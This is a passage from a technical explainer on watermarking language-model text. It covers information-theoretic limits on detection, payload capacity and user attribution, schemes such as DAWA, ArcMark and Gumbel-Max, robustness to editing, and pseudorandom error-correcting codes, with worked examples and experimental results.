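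The measure of distortion can also rule out invalid answers. KL divergence is infinite if the marked model gives any probability to an output that the original model would never write. So if a grammar mask has set the probability of every malformed output to zero, a limit on KL divergence prevents the marked model from producing any of them, while a limit on total variation distance would not.

### When the side information cannot be designed freely

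In the example with answers A, B and C, detection requires knowing that random numbers between 1/2 and 2/3 belong to C. These boundaries depend on the model's probabilities for that prompt, which a detector usually doesn't have. In their paper on the limits of statistical watermarking, He and colleagues asked whether a better choice of side information, which they call common randomness, would help. They studied zero-bit watermarks and compared side information whose distribution is fixed in advance with side information that the designer can adapt to the model's output.

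Adapting it does not lower the limit, but it does change what the detector must know.

| Side information | Detector that reaches the limit | Can it always reach the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and continuous, such as a random number between 0 and 1 | Deterministic, knows the model's probabilities | Yes |
| Fixed and discrete, such as a roll of a die | May need to randomise, knows the model's probabilities | No, only under certain conditions |
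| Adapted to the model's output | Deterministic, does not need the model | Yes |

Discrete side information can be too coarse to reach the lowest possible miss rate. Suppose the only shared randomness is one fair coin flip, and the model has 100 equally likely answers. A deterministic detector that flags an answer on heads would have a 50% false-alarm rate for that answer, so to stay within 1% it can never flag anything. A randomised detector could flag half of the answers on heads and the other half on tails, each with probability 2%. It would miss 98% of marked answers, although the lowest possible miss rate for 100 answers is zero. Real watermarks avoid this problem because a pseudorandom function can supply as many random bits as they need.

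With adapted side information, the random value can be either an answer or "none". In the three-answer example, it would be "A" or "B" with probability 1/4 each, "C" with probability 1/6 and "none" with probability 1/3. The detector flags a text if it matches the random value, so it doesn't need any probabilities. But the embedder needs them to draw the value, and the detector must somehow receive the same value.

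Many existing schemes fix both the side information and the detector in advance. He and colleagues worked out the loss for one such design, in which every side-information value is equally likely and the detector flags a text only if the text equals that value. The threshold α in the formula becomes 1 divided by the number of values, which must be at least the number of possible texts.

Suppose a model must reply with a four-digit code, and 100 of the 10,000 codes are valid and equally likely. Side information drawn only from the valid codes could bring the miss rate to zero at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it is drawn uniformly from all 10,000 codes, it is valid only 1% of the time, so the miss rate is 99%. The false-alarm rate is then 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% the operator allowed. As texts get longer, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially, and the design detects almost nothing.

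Gumbel-Max also fixes its side information and has a detector that uses no information about the model, but it loses much less. Suppose each answer is a single token and all K valid answers are equally likely. The software picks the answer with the largest random number, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags any answer whose number exceeds 0.99. It misses a marked answer only if all K numbers are below 0.99, which has probability 0.99^K. For ten answers, the miss rate is 90.4%, close to the limit of 90%. For 100 answers, it is 37%, although the limit is zero, and it falls to 1% at about 460 answers.

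A detector may also lack the model's exact probabilities and know only a lower bound on the min-entropy. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Long, Tsur and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for a single token. It derives the best detection rate that a scheme can guarantee for every distribution within that bound, given the sizes of the vocabulary and the side information. A simpler way of dividing the vocabulary came close to this rate.

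### Using the theorem one token at a time

The optimal schemes need a rule for every possible answer, which is impossible for answers longer than a few words. He and colleagues (2024) therefore applied the zero-bit scheme to each token separately, in a method called DAWA.

At each step, the random value is either a token or "none". The chance that it is a given token is the model's probability for that token, capped at 20%. If the value is a token, the model writes it. If it is "none", the model picks among the tokens with probabilities above 20%, in proportion to the excess. The detector counts how often the text matches the random values.

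The cap works like a false-alarm limit for each token. If ten tokens are equally likely, a marked text always matches, while an unmarked text matches 10% of the time. If two tokens are equally likely, a marked text matches 40% of the time and an unmarked text 20%. If one token has a probability of 99%, both rates are about 20%, so that token carries almost no signal.

The detector needs the next-token probabilities to recreate the named tokens, but it has neither the prompt nor the original model. DAWA estimates the probabilities with a smaller model that reads only the text. In the experiments, Llama2-7B estimated them for text from Llama2-13B.

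In tests on 200-token answers to long-form questions, DAWA caught 99.7% of the marked texts from Llama2-13B at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 99.1% for Gumbel-Max and 97.4% for the green-list rule. With the larger of two Mistral models, DAWA caught 99.9%, Gumbel-Max 97.0% and the green-list rule 98.3%.

The detector's estimates were therefore good enough for texts of this length. But 200 tokens of explanation usually contain far more than the 6.6 bits of min-entropy that the theorem requires at this false-alarm rate, so all three methods had plenty of signal to detect. The experiment doesn't show how close DAWA would come to the limit on a one-line answer, where the detector would also have much less text for estimating the probabilities.

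## How many bits per token a long output can carry

In the measurements given earlier, a 300-token story from a fully tuned model had about 330 bits of entropy. A watermark that hides a user number or a longer message in such a story can use nearly all of those bits, even without distortion, if the detector has the model's probabilities. Most detectors don't have them, and the limit can then be much lower.

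### Hiding a message in a finished work

Before language models, researchers mostly studied watermarks for works that already existed, such as photographs and recordings. The embedder slightly alters the original work, called the host, to carry a message. Distortion is the distance between the host and the marked copy. If no distortion is allowed, the marked copy is identical to the host and carries no message.

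The theory builds on work by Israel Gel'fand and Mark Pinsker (1980), who studied a sender that knows about interference the receiver cannot see. A computer memory with faulty cells is a simple example. Suppose that in every pair of cells, one is stuck at 0 or 1, and only the writer knows which cells are stuck and at what value. To store a bit, the writer sets the working cell so that the sum of the pair is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The reader can recover the bit from the sum without knowing which cell is stuck, so each pair stores one bit.

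Their general formula uses mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits that A reveals about B on average. The capacity is the largest possible value of

I(U;X) − I(U;S)

where S is the interference, X is what the receiver sees, and U is a code label that the sender chooses. The first term counts the bits that reach the receiver. The second counts the bits the sender uses up in fitting the label to the interference. Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan (2003) applied this theory to watermarking. The host takes the place of the interference, and an attacker may also alter the marked copy within a distortion limit.

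Older watermarking methods alter a finished work, whereas a language model can embed a watermark as it generates text. In 2025, He and colleagues compared the older problem to writing on dirty paper, and text watermarking to producing the dirt while writing. For generated text, distortion is the distance between the probability distributions of outputs with and without the watermark. A watermark can carry a message with zero distortion because the key and the message together determine which of the model's usual outputs the user receives.

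### The entropy-rate theorem

In 2025 He and colleagues proved that if tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the most bits per token a distortion-free watermark can carry equals the entropy per token. In 2026 He and colleagues extended the result to stationary ergodic sources, for which the limit is the entropy rate, the average entropy per token over a long text. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic if any single long output shows its average behaviour.

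The proof that no scheme can do better follows the information from the message to the decoder. The side information alone reveals nothing about the message, so whatever the decoder learns must come through the text, and a text cannot convey more bits than its own entropy H(X). If the decoder is wrong with probability P, a standard result called Fano's inequality says that it still lacks at most 1 + P log2(m) bits of the message, where m is the number of possible messages. Therefore

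log2(m) ≤ H(X) + 1 + P log2(m)

With a miss rate of 1%, the 330-bit story can carry a payload of at most 334 bits. This inequality doesn't require a stationary source, so it also holds for real chatbot answers, whose entropy changes as they go on.

*QuantileMark* (2026) derives a similar limit for single tokens in its own scheme, where a token with probability p can reveal at most log2(1/p) bits about the watermark. A token with a probability of 1/2 can reveal at most 1 bit, and "np" after "import numpy as", with a probability of 99%, can reveal at most 0.015 bits. The average of log2(1/p) over the model's choices is the entropy, so the two limits agree on average.

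The matching construction relies on the fact that long outputs from a stationary ergodic source are almost equally likely. If the entropy rate is h, nearly every output of T tokens has a probability close to 2^(−Th), and there are about 2^(Th) such outputs. The cyclic rule for equally likely short answers therefore works here too, with the typical outputs arranged in the circle. To keep false alarms at α, the payload can be at most about

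log2(m) = Th − log2(1/α)

A 1% false-alarm limit uses 6.6 bits, whatever the length of the text. As the text grows, the bits this limit uses per token and the miss rate both approach zero.

Nobody could list 2^330 stories, so this construction only proves that the rate is possible. He and colleagues suggest arithmetic coding, a compression method that converts between bits and tokens step by step, as a practical substitute. The decoder then needs the model's probabilities at every step.

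If some distortion is allowed, the embedder can first switch to a source with more entropy. If the marked source may differ from the original by a KL divergence of at most d bits per token, the rate cannot exceed the highest entropy rate of any source within that limit. For independent tokens, the embedder gets the most entropy by raising every token's probability to the same power and rescaling, as a higher temperature does.

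Suppose the model chooses at every step between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to 75% and 25% and raises the entropy to 0.81 bits, with a KL divergence of 0.13 bits from the original distribution. The watermark can then carry 0.34 more bits per token. If the less likely option breaks the user's instruction, the model gains this capacity by breaking the instruction more often.

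### When the detector does not know the probabilities

The decoder in He and colleagues' construction can recognise typical outputs because it knows the model's distribution. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) works out the capacity when the detector has only the key and the text.

In their model, chance supplies a new next-token distribution Q at every step, independently of the earlier steps. The embedder sees Q only when it is about to write that token, and the detector never sees it. The embedder combines the message and the side information into a random value W, and a fixed rule turns W and Q into the token X. The capacity is the largest possible value of

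I(W;X)

subject to the condition that, for every Q, the rule produces each token with the probability Q gives it. This condition applies to averages over the side information. If a mark had to leave the distribution unchanged under each fixed key, the message could have no effect on the text and the capacity would be zero.

In one solved case, every step offers two equally likely tokens, so each step has 1 bit of entropy. All pairs from the vocabulary are equally common. The detector receives the token the model wrote but not the alternative.

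A vocabulary of three words shows what this costs. Suppose the words are "apple", "bread" and "cheese", and the model may choose between two of them. To send a 0, the embedder writes whichever comes first in the alphabet, and to send a 1, whichever comes later. (A key bit scrambles the message first, so that 0 and 1 are equally common.)

- If the text contains "apple", the bit is 0, because no word comes before "apple".
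- If it contains "cheese", the bit is 1.
- If it contains "bread", the alternative may have been "apple" or "cheese", and the detector learns nothing.

Each word appears a third of the time, so the detector learns 2/3 of a bit per token on average.

In a large vocabulary, most words are more like "bread". Let x be the share of the vocabulary that comes before the word in the text. The alternative came earlier in the alphabet with probability x and later with probability 1 − x. The detector's remaining uncertainty about the bit is therefore the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x:

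h₂(x) = x log2(1/x) + (1 − x) log2(1/(1 − x))

A word at the 1% point leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but a word in the middle leaves the full bit. All positions are equally common, so the average uncertainty is the integral of h₂(x) from 0 to 1. The first term of h₂ contributes 1/(4 ln 2), and by symmetry so does the second. The capacity is therefore

1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.2787 bits per token

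The other 0.7213 bits can be recovered only with the rejected token. A detector given both candidates could recover the whole bit.

Gilani and colleagues proved that no rule does better than the alphabetical one. For each value of W, a rule has to pick a winner from every pair of tokens. All tokens are equally common overall, so the detector gets the most information when the wins for each W are spread as unequally as possible among the tokens. This happens in a strict ranking, where the top token beats every other token, the second loses only to the top one, and so on. The alphabetical rule uses one such ranking and its reverse.

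A detector should do better on ordinary text than in the two-token case, where the preceding words give no hint about the candidates. Someone who reads "The weather today was cold and overcast" can guess that "grey" was another option. A detector can make such guesses with its own language model, as DAWA does with a smaller model that reads only the text. Nobody has calculated the capacity for realistic next-token distributions, so it is not known how much of the missing capacity a detector could recover this way.

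### What the embedder gains by looking ahead

The missing 0.72 bits also depend on the order in which the embedder has to work. In the memory example, the writer knows about both cells before filling either. A writer who had to fill the first cell without knowing about the second would get the sum wrong a quarter of the time, because the second cell is the stuck one half the time and its value is wrong in half of those cases.

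An embedder using an ordinary language model is in this position, because the distribution for the token after next depends on the next token. To compute that distribution in advance, the software would have to run the model once for every possible next token. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of tokens it looks ahead.

Diffusion language models instead start with a block of blank positions and fill it in over several passes, so they have probabilities for several positions at once. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) treats these probabilities as interference that the embedder knows in advance. The capacity then has Gel'fand and Pinsker's form, I(U;X) − I(U;S), where S stands for the next-token distributions. The watermark may distort the text slightly, provided the total variation distance goes to zero as the text gets longer.

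For the two-token case, the scheme divides the vocabulary into two halves and uses the message to determine which half each token comes from. About half of all pairs have one token in each half, so the embedder can choose either half. In the other pairs, both tokens are in the same half, so the position is like a memory cell stuck at one value. The embedder can see which positions are stuck before it writes the block, and a suitable code carries 0.5 bits per token.

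The formula allows a still higher rate if every token has its own label, instead of one label for each half. U then equals X, and I(U;X) − I(U;S) becomes the full entropy of 1 bit. An embedder that could see all the upcoming distributions could therefore hide as much as if the detector had them too, at least in very long texts where the distributions don't depend on the embedder's earlier choices.

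Guo and colleagues simulated a practical version with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. They used two blocks of eight tokens, with 20 candidate texts for each block. At an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token, the scheme carried 0.375 bits per token, or 75% of the entropy, with fewer than 10% of the bits wrong. If 10% of the bits were wrong and the errors were independent, nearly half of all six-bit messages would contain an error. The decoder also had to know the candidates and their probabilities, and the computation grows exponentially with the length of the text.

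### How ArcMark works

ArcMark is a distortion-free scheme for ordinary language models, and its detector needs only the key and the text. Older multi-bit schemes often assign each token one part of the message. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes one of them, MPAC, which uses the preceding text to pick a position in the message and then marks the next token according to the bit there. If the tokens assigned to a bit are predictable, the detector may fail to recover that bit, and so the whole message.

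ArcMark makes every token depend on the whole message. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the key together with the three preceding tokens. The result determines a random number for each bit of the message, a random arrangement of the vocabulary around a circle, and a random rotation.
2. It adds up the random numbers that belong to message bits equal to 1, divides by a fixed number p, and keeps the remainder. If the message is 101, the random numbers are 5, 2 and 6, and p is 8, the sum is 11 and the remainder is 3.
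3. It marks the point that lies this fraction of the way round the circle, here 3/8, and turns it by the random rotation. The result is the target.
4. It adjusts the next-token probabilities to favour tokens close to the target. The adjustment minimises the average distance to the target, on the condition that averaging over all rotations gives back the model's own probabilities. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.
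5. It draws the token from the adjusted probabilities.

If the model has two equally likely tokens, the software picks the one closer to the target. On average, the chosen token lies 60 degrees from the target. If only one token is possible, the average is 90 degrees, the same as for a token placed at random.

To read the message, the detector recomputes the random values and tries every possible message. Each message gives a target for every token. The detector adds up the distances between tokens and targets and returns the message with the smallest total. Free tokens average less than 90 degrees from the true message's targets, while a wrong message's targets are unrelated to the tokens. This search is quick for a two-byte (16-bit) payload, which has 65,536 possible messages, but takes much longer for a four-byte payload, which has 4.3 billion.

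In the two-token case, Gilani and colleagues proved that ArcMark reaches the capacity of 0.2787 bits per token if the detector scores distances with a particular logarithmic formula. In their experiments they used plain distances, which worked about as well.

### How well ArcMark does in practice

Gilani and colleagues tested ArcMark on continuations of news text at a temperature of 1, keeping the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They compared it mainly with BiMark, which embeds one message bit per token and is also distortion-free by design. The table shows message accuracy, the share of texts from which the detector recovered the entire message, for a two-byte payload and unedited text.

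| Tokens | Llama3-8B, ArcMark | Llama3-8B, BiMark | Qwen3-8B, ArcMark | Qwen3-8B, BiMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.8% | 15.3% | 46.6% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 90.3% | 53.0% | 80.5% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 85.6% | 91.6% | 73.7% |
| 300 | 97.6% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 83.1% |

In further tests with payloads of one, three and four bytes, ArcMark matched or beat BiMark at every size, and its lead grew with the payload. Larger payloads are harder for both methods because one wrong bit makes the whole message wrong.

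Even so, ArcMark uses only a small part of the text's entropy. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and its base-2 logarithm gives bits per token. The unmarked 300-token texts had average perplexities of 5.4 for Llama3-8B and 3.9 for Qwen3-8B, or roughly 2.4 and 2.0 bits per token. Each text had about 600 to 700 bits of entropy, and a two-byte message uses less than 3% of it. At 100 tokens the share is 6% to 8%, but 10% to 20% of the messages are lost.

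Accuracy on Qwen3-8B also rose slowly at the end, by only two percentage points between 200 and 300 tokens, possibly because some texts had far less entropy than average and so gained little from extra length.

A detector that always returns the closest message would also return one for human writing. To avoid this, ArcMark can reject a text if the closest message's total distance is too large. With a one-byte payload and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 73% to 87% of marked 50-token texts, depending on the model, while BiMark detected 81% to 86%. At 150 tokens, both detected at least 95%. BiMark was usually slightly better at detecting marked text but much worse at recovering messages.

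Perplexity is also a check on distortion. For 300-token texts from Qwen3-8B, it averaged 3.94 without a watermark, 3.82 to 3.89 with ArcMark, and 4.12 to 4.19 with BiMark. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.37, 5.09 to 5.16, and 5.77 to 5.83. ArcMark stayed closer to the unmarked text than BiMark did, but on Llama3-8B its perplexity was 4% to 5% lower than that of the unmarked text, a gap of more than two standard errors. With a two-byte payload, there was no such gap at 50 tokens. Repetition may explain the gap. When the same three tokens recur, ArcMark reuses the same random values, which makes the model more likely to repeat itself. ArcMark preserves the distribution at each step when averaged over keys, but that doesn't prevent this repetition.

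Three further tests looked at the usefulness of text with a two-byte payload:

| Test | Model | Unmarked | ArcMark | BiMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, F1 score | Llama3-8B | 0.646 | 0.615 | 0.617 |
| Question answering, F1 score | Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.599 |
| Code completion, similarity to the original | Llama3-8B | 0.562 | 0.540 | 0.526 |
| Code completion, similarity to the original | Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.598 |
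| Programming problems solved within five attempts | Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming problems solved within five attempts | Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 79.7% | 76.9% |

In the question-answering test, the marked model continued a passage, and a separate model answered a question from the result. Each test used 200 examples or fewer, with standard errors of two to three percentage points. The results rule out a large loss of quality but not a loss of a few points, such as the 4.8-point drop for Llama3-8B on the programming problems. None of the tests measured whether the model followed detailed instructions.

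### The cost of naming one user

A user number is a payload with a stricter error requirement, because a mistake accuses an innocent person. Li and colleagues calculated how long a text must be for a distortion-free watermark to identify one of N users. If h is the entropy rate in bits per token and δ is the highest acceptable chance of naming an innocent user, the length is about

(log2(N) + log2(1/δ)) / h tokens

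With a million users and a δ of 1%, log2(N) is 19.9 bits and log2(1/δ) is 6.6 bits, for a total of 26.6 bits. That takes 27 tokens at 1 bit per token, or 266 tokens at 0.1 bits per token. Short answers need the same 26.6 bits, measured as min-entropy. In a long text, the entropy rate can replace min-entropy because the typical outputs are almost equally likely.

| Users | 1 bit per token | 0.3 bits per token | 0.1 bits per token |
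|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 tokens | 55 tokens | 166 tokens |
| 1 million | 27 tokens | 89 tokens | 266 tokens |
| 1 billion | 37 tokens | 122 tokens | 365 tokens |

The type of output affects the required length more than the number of users does. Multiplying the number of users by 1,000 adds only 10 bits to the signal needed to identify one of them, while dividing the entropy rate by ten makes the required text ten times as long. At the 0.30 to 0.43 bits per token measured earlier for reasoning about science and maths questions, identifying one of a million users takes 62 to 89 tokens.

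The scheme behind this formula gives every user a separate key, which is a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, the software lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and writes the token on which the user's next number falls. To attribute a text, the decoder does two things:

1. It computes the probability of the text under the unmarked model. If this is δ/N or more, it names nobody.
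2. Otherwise, it looks for a key that reproduces the text token for token and names the owner of that key.

An innocent user's key would have produced one particular text from the same prompt. The chance that someone else received that text is the text's probability, and the decoder accepts only texts whose probability is below δ/N. The chance of accusing a given innocent user is therefore below δ/N, and the chance of accusing anyone innocent is below δ. This guarantee holds for every length and every source, because the decoder rejects texts that are too short or too predictable to meet the threshold.

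No method can do much better when N is large, because identifying one of N users takes log2(N) bits and, by Fano's inequality, a text can supply no more bits than its entropy.

The formula assumes that the decoder knows the prompt, the model's probabilities and every user's key, and that nobody has changed a word. Without the probabilities, the text may have to be much longer. In the two-token case, the decoder would then get 0.2787 bits per token, so the 19.9 bits needed to identify one of a million users would take at least 72 tokens instead of 20, not counting any extra tokens needed to limit false accusations.

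### Checking the formula on language models

Li and colleagues tested parts of this theory on three small models. On GPT-2, Gumbel-Max sampling left the entropy almost unchanged, at 5.50 bits per token with the watermark and 5.42 without it. They also tried 8,000 keys in one fixed context, and each of the 20 most likely tokens appeared at a rate within 0.006 of the model's probability for it.

They then compared naming a user with and without the probability check. Without it, the decoder names any user whose key fits the text, so the text must be long enough to make chance matches rare. That length depends on collision entropy, which is lower than Shannon entropy. The ratio of Shannon to collision entropy was 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the check cuts the required length by almost 40% for all three models. To name one of a million users at a δ of 1%,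 GPT-2 would need about 5 tokens with the check and 8 without it.

These lengths come from putting measured entropies into the formulas. The direct test of false accusations used simulated biased coin flips and up to 4 billion users. With the check, the rate of false accusations was at most 11% of the permitted level at every length tested. Without it, the rate was 10 to 10,000 times the permitted level.

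The three models also have far more entropy than a modern assistant, so the ratio of about 1.6 may not carry over.

### Text that is detectable but not attributable

Recognising that a text is machine-made takes less signal than identifying the user who requested it. A provider can therefore be confident, over a range of lengths, that its model wrote a text but be unable to identify the user.

Li and colleagues proved this for watermarks that change the model's probabilities, such as the green-list rule. Let Δ be the largest KL divergence per token, in bits, between the marked and unmarked distributions. For a text of n tokens, any method of naming the user is wrong with a probability of at least

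1 − (nΔ + 1) / log2(N)

With a million users and a Δ of 0.1, at least 45% of attributions are wrong at 100 tokens, and at least 70% at 50 tokens. If everyone's text carries a common signal, the length needed for detection doesn't depend on the number of users. The gap between the length needed for detection and the length needed for attribution therefore widens by a fixed number of tokens each time the number of users doubles.

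The measurements used GPT-2 with a green list that contained a quarter of the vocabulary and a bonus of 2. With the right key, 62% of the tokens were green, compared with 25% for any other key. Detection was almost certain from about 28 tokens, whatever the number of users. The length at which half of the attributions were correct rose by 2.3 tokens each time the number of users doubled, from 16 tokens for 256 users to 61 tokens for 268 million. A 40-token text from a service with 268 million users would almost certainly be detected as machine-made, but most attempts to identify the user would fail. With 256 users, half of the attributions were correct before detection became reliable.

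A distortion-free watermark has a similar gap. With one key for all users, a zero-bit mark needs 6.6 bits of min-entropy at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and identifying one of a million users at the same error level takes another 20 bits. At 0.1 bits per token, the zero-bit mark needs about 66 tokens, and identifying the user needs about 266 in total. Any further payload draws on the same entropy, so recording which of 256 model versions produced the text takes 8 more bits, or another 80 tokens.

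## How much signal survives editing

All the limits so far assume that the detector receives exactly what the model wrote. Users often shorten an answer, correct a name or swap one word for another before passing it on. The formula for identifying one of N users relies on a decoder that fails if a single word changes. Li and colleagues leave open how long a text must be to identify its user after editing.

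### Editing as noise

If the detector computes its side information from the m preceding tokens, a position keeps its signal only when its own token and those m tokens are unchanged. Otherwise the random numbers are unrelated to the token, as in human writing. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan et al., 2024) therefore treats an edited text as a mixture in which each token carries signal with probability ε and is otherwise noise.

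If each token has a 10% chance of being replaced by a user, ε is 0.9^(m+1) for a rule that looks back m tokens. That is 81% for a rule that looks back one token and 66% for one that looks back three, as ArcMark does. At 66%, a text must be 2.3 times as long as an unedited one to give the same z-score.

Predictable text makes this worse. For Gumbel-Max, let ε be the share of tokens that survive editing and Δ the probability that the model writes something other than its most likely token. Li, Ruan and colleagues study long texts of n tokens in which both quantities shrink as the text grows, with ε close to n^(−p) and Δ close to n^(−q). They prove that reliable detection is possible if q + 2p < 1 and impossible if q + 2p > 1, so n × ε² × Δ must grow with the length. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as much text, and halving Δ about twice as much.

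Most detectors add up a score for every token, and they work only if n × ε² × Δ² grows. If the likeliest token typically has a probability of 99% instead of 90%, Δ is ten times smaller, so these detectors need roughly 100 times as much text, while the best possible detector needs ten times as much. Li, Ruan and colleagues built a detector that matches the best possible scaling without knowing ε or Δ. It compares the whole distribution of the random numbers with the even spread expected in unmarked text. In predictable text, the signal comes mainly from a few unlikely tokens that the software picked because their random numbers were very close to 1, and a sum over all tokens can hide it.

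They also measured the loss on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.3. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms cut the share of texts detected from 87.8% to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% with the strongest signal cut it to 30.2%. Finding those tokens requires the key, but the result suggests a small part of a low-temperature text carries most of its signal.

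### Codes that look random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it despite errors. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose codewords also look like random bits to anyone without the key. Such a code supplies a new string of bits for each answer, and all the strings share a hidden pattern. If a provider instead used one secret string for every answer, the first word of every answer would be biased in the same direction.

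1. The key specifies many small groups of positions.
2. For each answer, the software draws a random string of bits in which every group has an even sum, then flips a few bits at random.
3. The software uses this string as its source of randomness when it chooses tokens, so that each token tends to agree with the corresponding bit.
4. The detector turns the text back into bits and counts the groups with an even sum. In unrelated text, about half of them have one.

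Suppose for now that every token is a single bit, and that the model gives 0 a probability of 90% and 1 a probability of 10%. Sampling from the model is then the same as writing a fair random bit 20% of the time and a 0 the rest. The software replaces the fair bit with the codeword's bit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The text then agrees with the codeword 60% of the time, 20% by design and 40% by chance. So 40% of the bits differ from the codeword before anyone edits the text.

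If each bit is wrong independently with probability e, a group of t bits has an even sum with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

To tell this from one half, the detector needs about 1/(1 − 2e)^(2t) groups. With groups of five bits and an editor who flips 10% of the bits at random, it needs about nine groups if the model's choices were all 50/50. If they were 90/10, it needs about 10 million groups for the unedited text and 90 million for the edited text. Editing multiplies the requirement by nine in both cases, but predictable text uses up nearly all of the code's redundancy before any editing. A code can't have more independent groups than bits, so the text must carry at least as many bits as the number of groups the detector needs.

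Christ and Gunn's codes tolerate any fixed share of wrong bits below one half, given enough text. Their watermark is undetectable, meaning no efficient test can distinguish marked answers from ordinary ones without the key, even after many queries. This guarantee is stronger than leaving the distribution unchanged on average over keys.

The guarantee depends on an unproved assumption about a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Someone chooses n secret bits and reveals whether many random selections of them have odd or even sums, but gives the wrong answer a fixed share of the time. The task is to tell these answers from coin flips. Christ and Gunn assume that nobody can do this in about 2^√n steps. They also offer an alternative that assumes less about LPN but also assumes that a second problem is hard. The best known methods for LPN take at least about 2^(n/log n) steps, which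 is far more than 2^√n when n is large. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) report in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that nobody has improved on that figure in over 20 years. They also show that a standard framework for proving such problems hard cannot rule out faster methods.

### Why large vocabularies raised the entropy requirement

Since real tokens are not single bits, Christ and Gunn suggest writing each one as a binary number, which takes 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the choice has at most one bit of entropy, but the code needs randomness across all 16 positions. To keep a fixed share of the positions free to vary, the entropy per token has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

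One proposed scheme gives common tokens short binary codes and uses only the first bit of each code. This works if the first bit is unpredictable, which requires the model's choices to resemble the word frequencies used to design the codes. If the codes for "overcast" and "grey" both begin with 0, a choice between them carries no signal.

Golowich and Moitra (2024) use a code with a large alphabet instead of bits. Each symbol records a position in an underlying binary code, so an insertion or deletion does not misalign every later symbol. Their scheme withstands almost any share of arbitrary edits. But it assigns each token to a random symbol, and the resulting symbols must cover the alphabet almost evenly. The required entropy therefore grows with the logarithm of the alphabet size, and the alphabet size grows with the level of security.

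### A guarantee at one bit per token

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, removed the dependence on vocabulary size by turning each token into one bit. Their scheme divides the output into blocks, with one codeword per block, and works as follows:

1. For each block, the key assigns every token in the vocabulary a random bit.
2. At each step, the software draws two candidate tokens independently from the model's distribution.
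3. If the candidates have different bits, the software writes the one that matches the codeword.
4. If they have the same bit, it writes either one at random.

If two tokens are equally likely, the two candidates differ half the time, and when they do, their bits differ half the time. The software can therefore choose the matching token in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the token matches by chance half the time, so 5/8 of tokens match overall. One layer of SynthID-Text's tournament produces the same share of green tokens for such a pair.

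The guarantee requires that, in a long enough stretch, a fixed share of the tokens each had a probability of at most 1/2 when the model wrote them, so each carried at least one bit of surprisal. The other tokens may be completely predictable. If a quarter of the tokens qualify, about 53% of all bits match the codeword.

The scheme then withstands random substitution of any fixed share of tokens below one half. "Random" means that chance decides which tokens change and each replacement depends only on the original token. This covers swapping words for synonyms or blacking them out, but not rewriting a sentence to suit its context.

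The proof separates the tokens that the codeword determined from the rest. The rest match their bits half the time, and still do after a substitution that ignores the codeword. Let c be the share of tokens that the codeword determined. In the worst case, every substitution among them turns a match into a mismatch. If the editor replaces a share r of the tokens, the match rate is still at least

1/2 + c(1/2 − r)

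This stays above one half as long as r is below one half. If a quarter of the tokens qualify, c is 1/16, and the excess over one half falls from 3.1 percentage points without editing to 2.5 at r = 10% and 0.6 at r = 40%.

That margin can be very small in practice. Tsur and colleagues found that one token dominates most steps in routine tasks. If only 10% of tokens qualify, the excess is 1.25 points before any editing. The proof also requires a long text, with n qualifying blocks at a security level of n. At a level of 128 with 1,000-bit codewords, that would be 128,000 tokens, far more than a typical chatbot answer.

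### What remains conditional

Deletions are harder because they shift every later bit. If each position had its own assignment of bits to tokens, one deletion would make the detector use the wrong assignment for every later token. Mazor and colleagues therefore keep one assignment for a whole block. But if a model keeps choosing between the same two tokens and both have the same bit, the block carries no signal. Errors within a block can thus be strongly correlated, so the code must correct errors in any arrangement. No known binary code does this while tolerating a large share of random deletions.

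Otherwise, the scheme must assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. Mazor and colleagues consider this unrealistic for ordinary language, where stock phrases and standard openings are much more predictable than the text around them.

For arbitrary edits, the scheme uses a 2025 code by Christ, Golowich and colleagues. The share of edits it can tolerate is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of qualifying tokens, so halving the share of qualifying tokens reduces the tolerable share of edits to about a sixteenth of its previous value.

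| Scheme | Entropy needed per token | Editing tolerated | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Grows with log of vocabulary size | Random substitution of just under half | LPN |
| Christ and Gunn, with deletions | Grows with log of vocabulary size | The same, plus random deletion of any share below 100% | LPN, and independent embedding errors |
| Golowich and Moitra | Grows with the security level | Almost any share of arbitrary edits | Certain simple pseudorandom functions exist |
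| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Grows with log of vocabulary size | A small share of arbitrary edits | Certain shuffled codes look random |
| Mazor and colleagues | Constant | Random substitution of just under half | LPN |
| Mazor and colleagues, with deletions | Constant | The same, plus random deletion of any share below 100% | LPN and independent errors, or a code not yet known |
| Mazor and colleagues, arbitrary edits | Constant, across the whole output | A small share of arbitrary edits | Certain shuffled codes look random |

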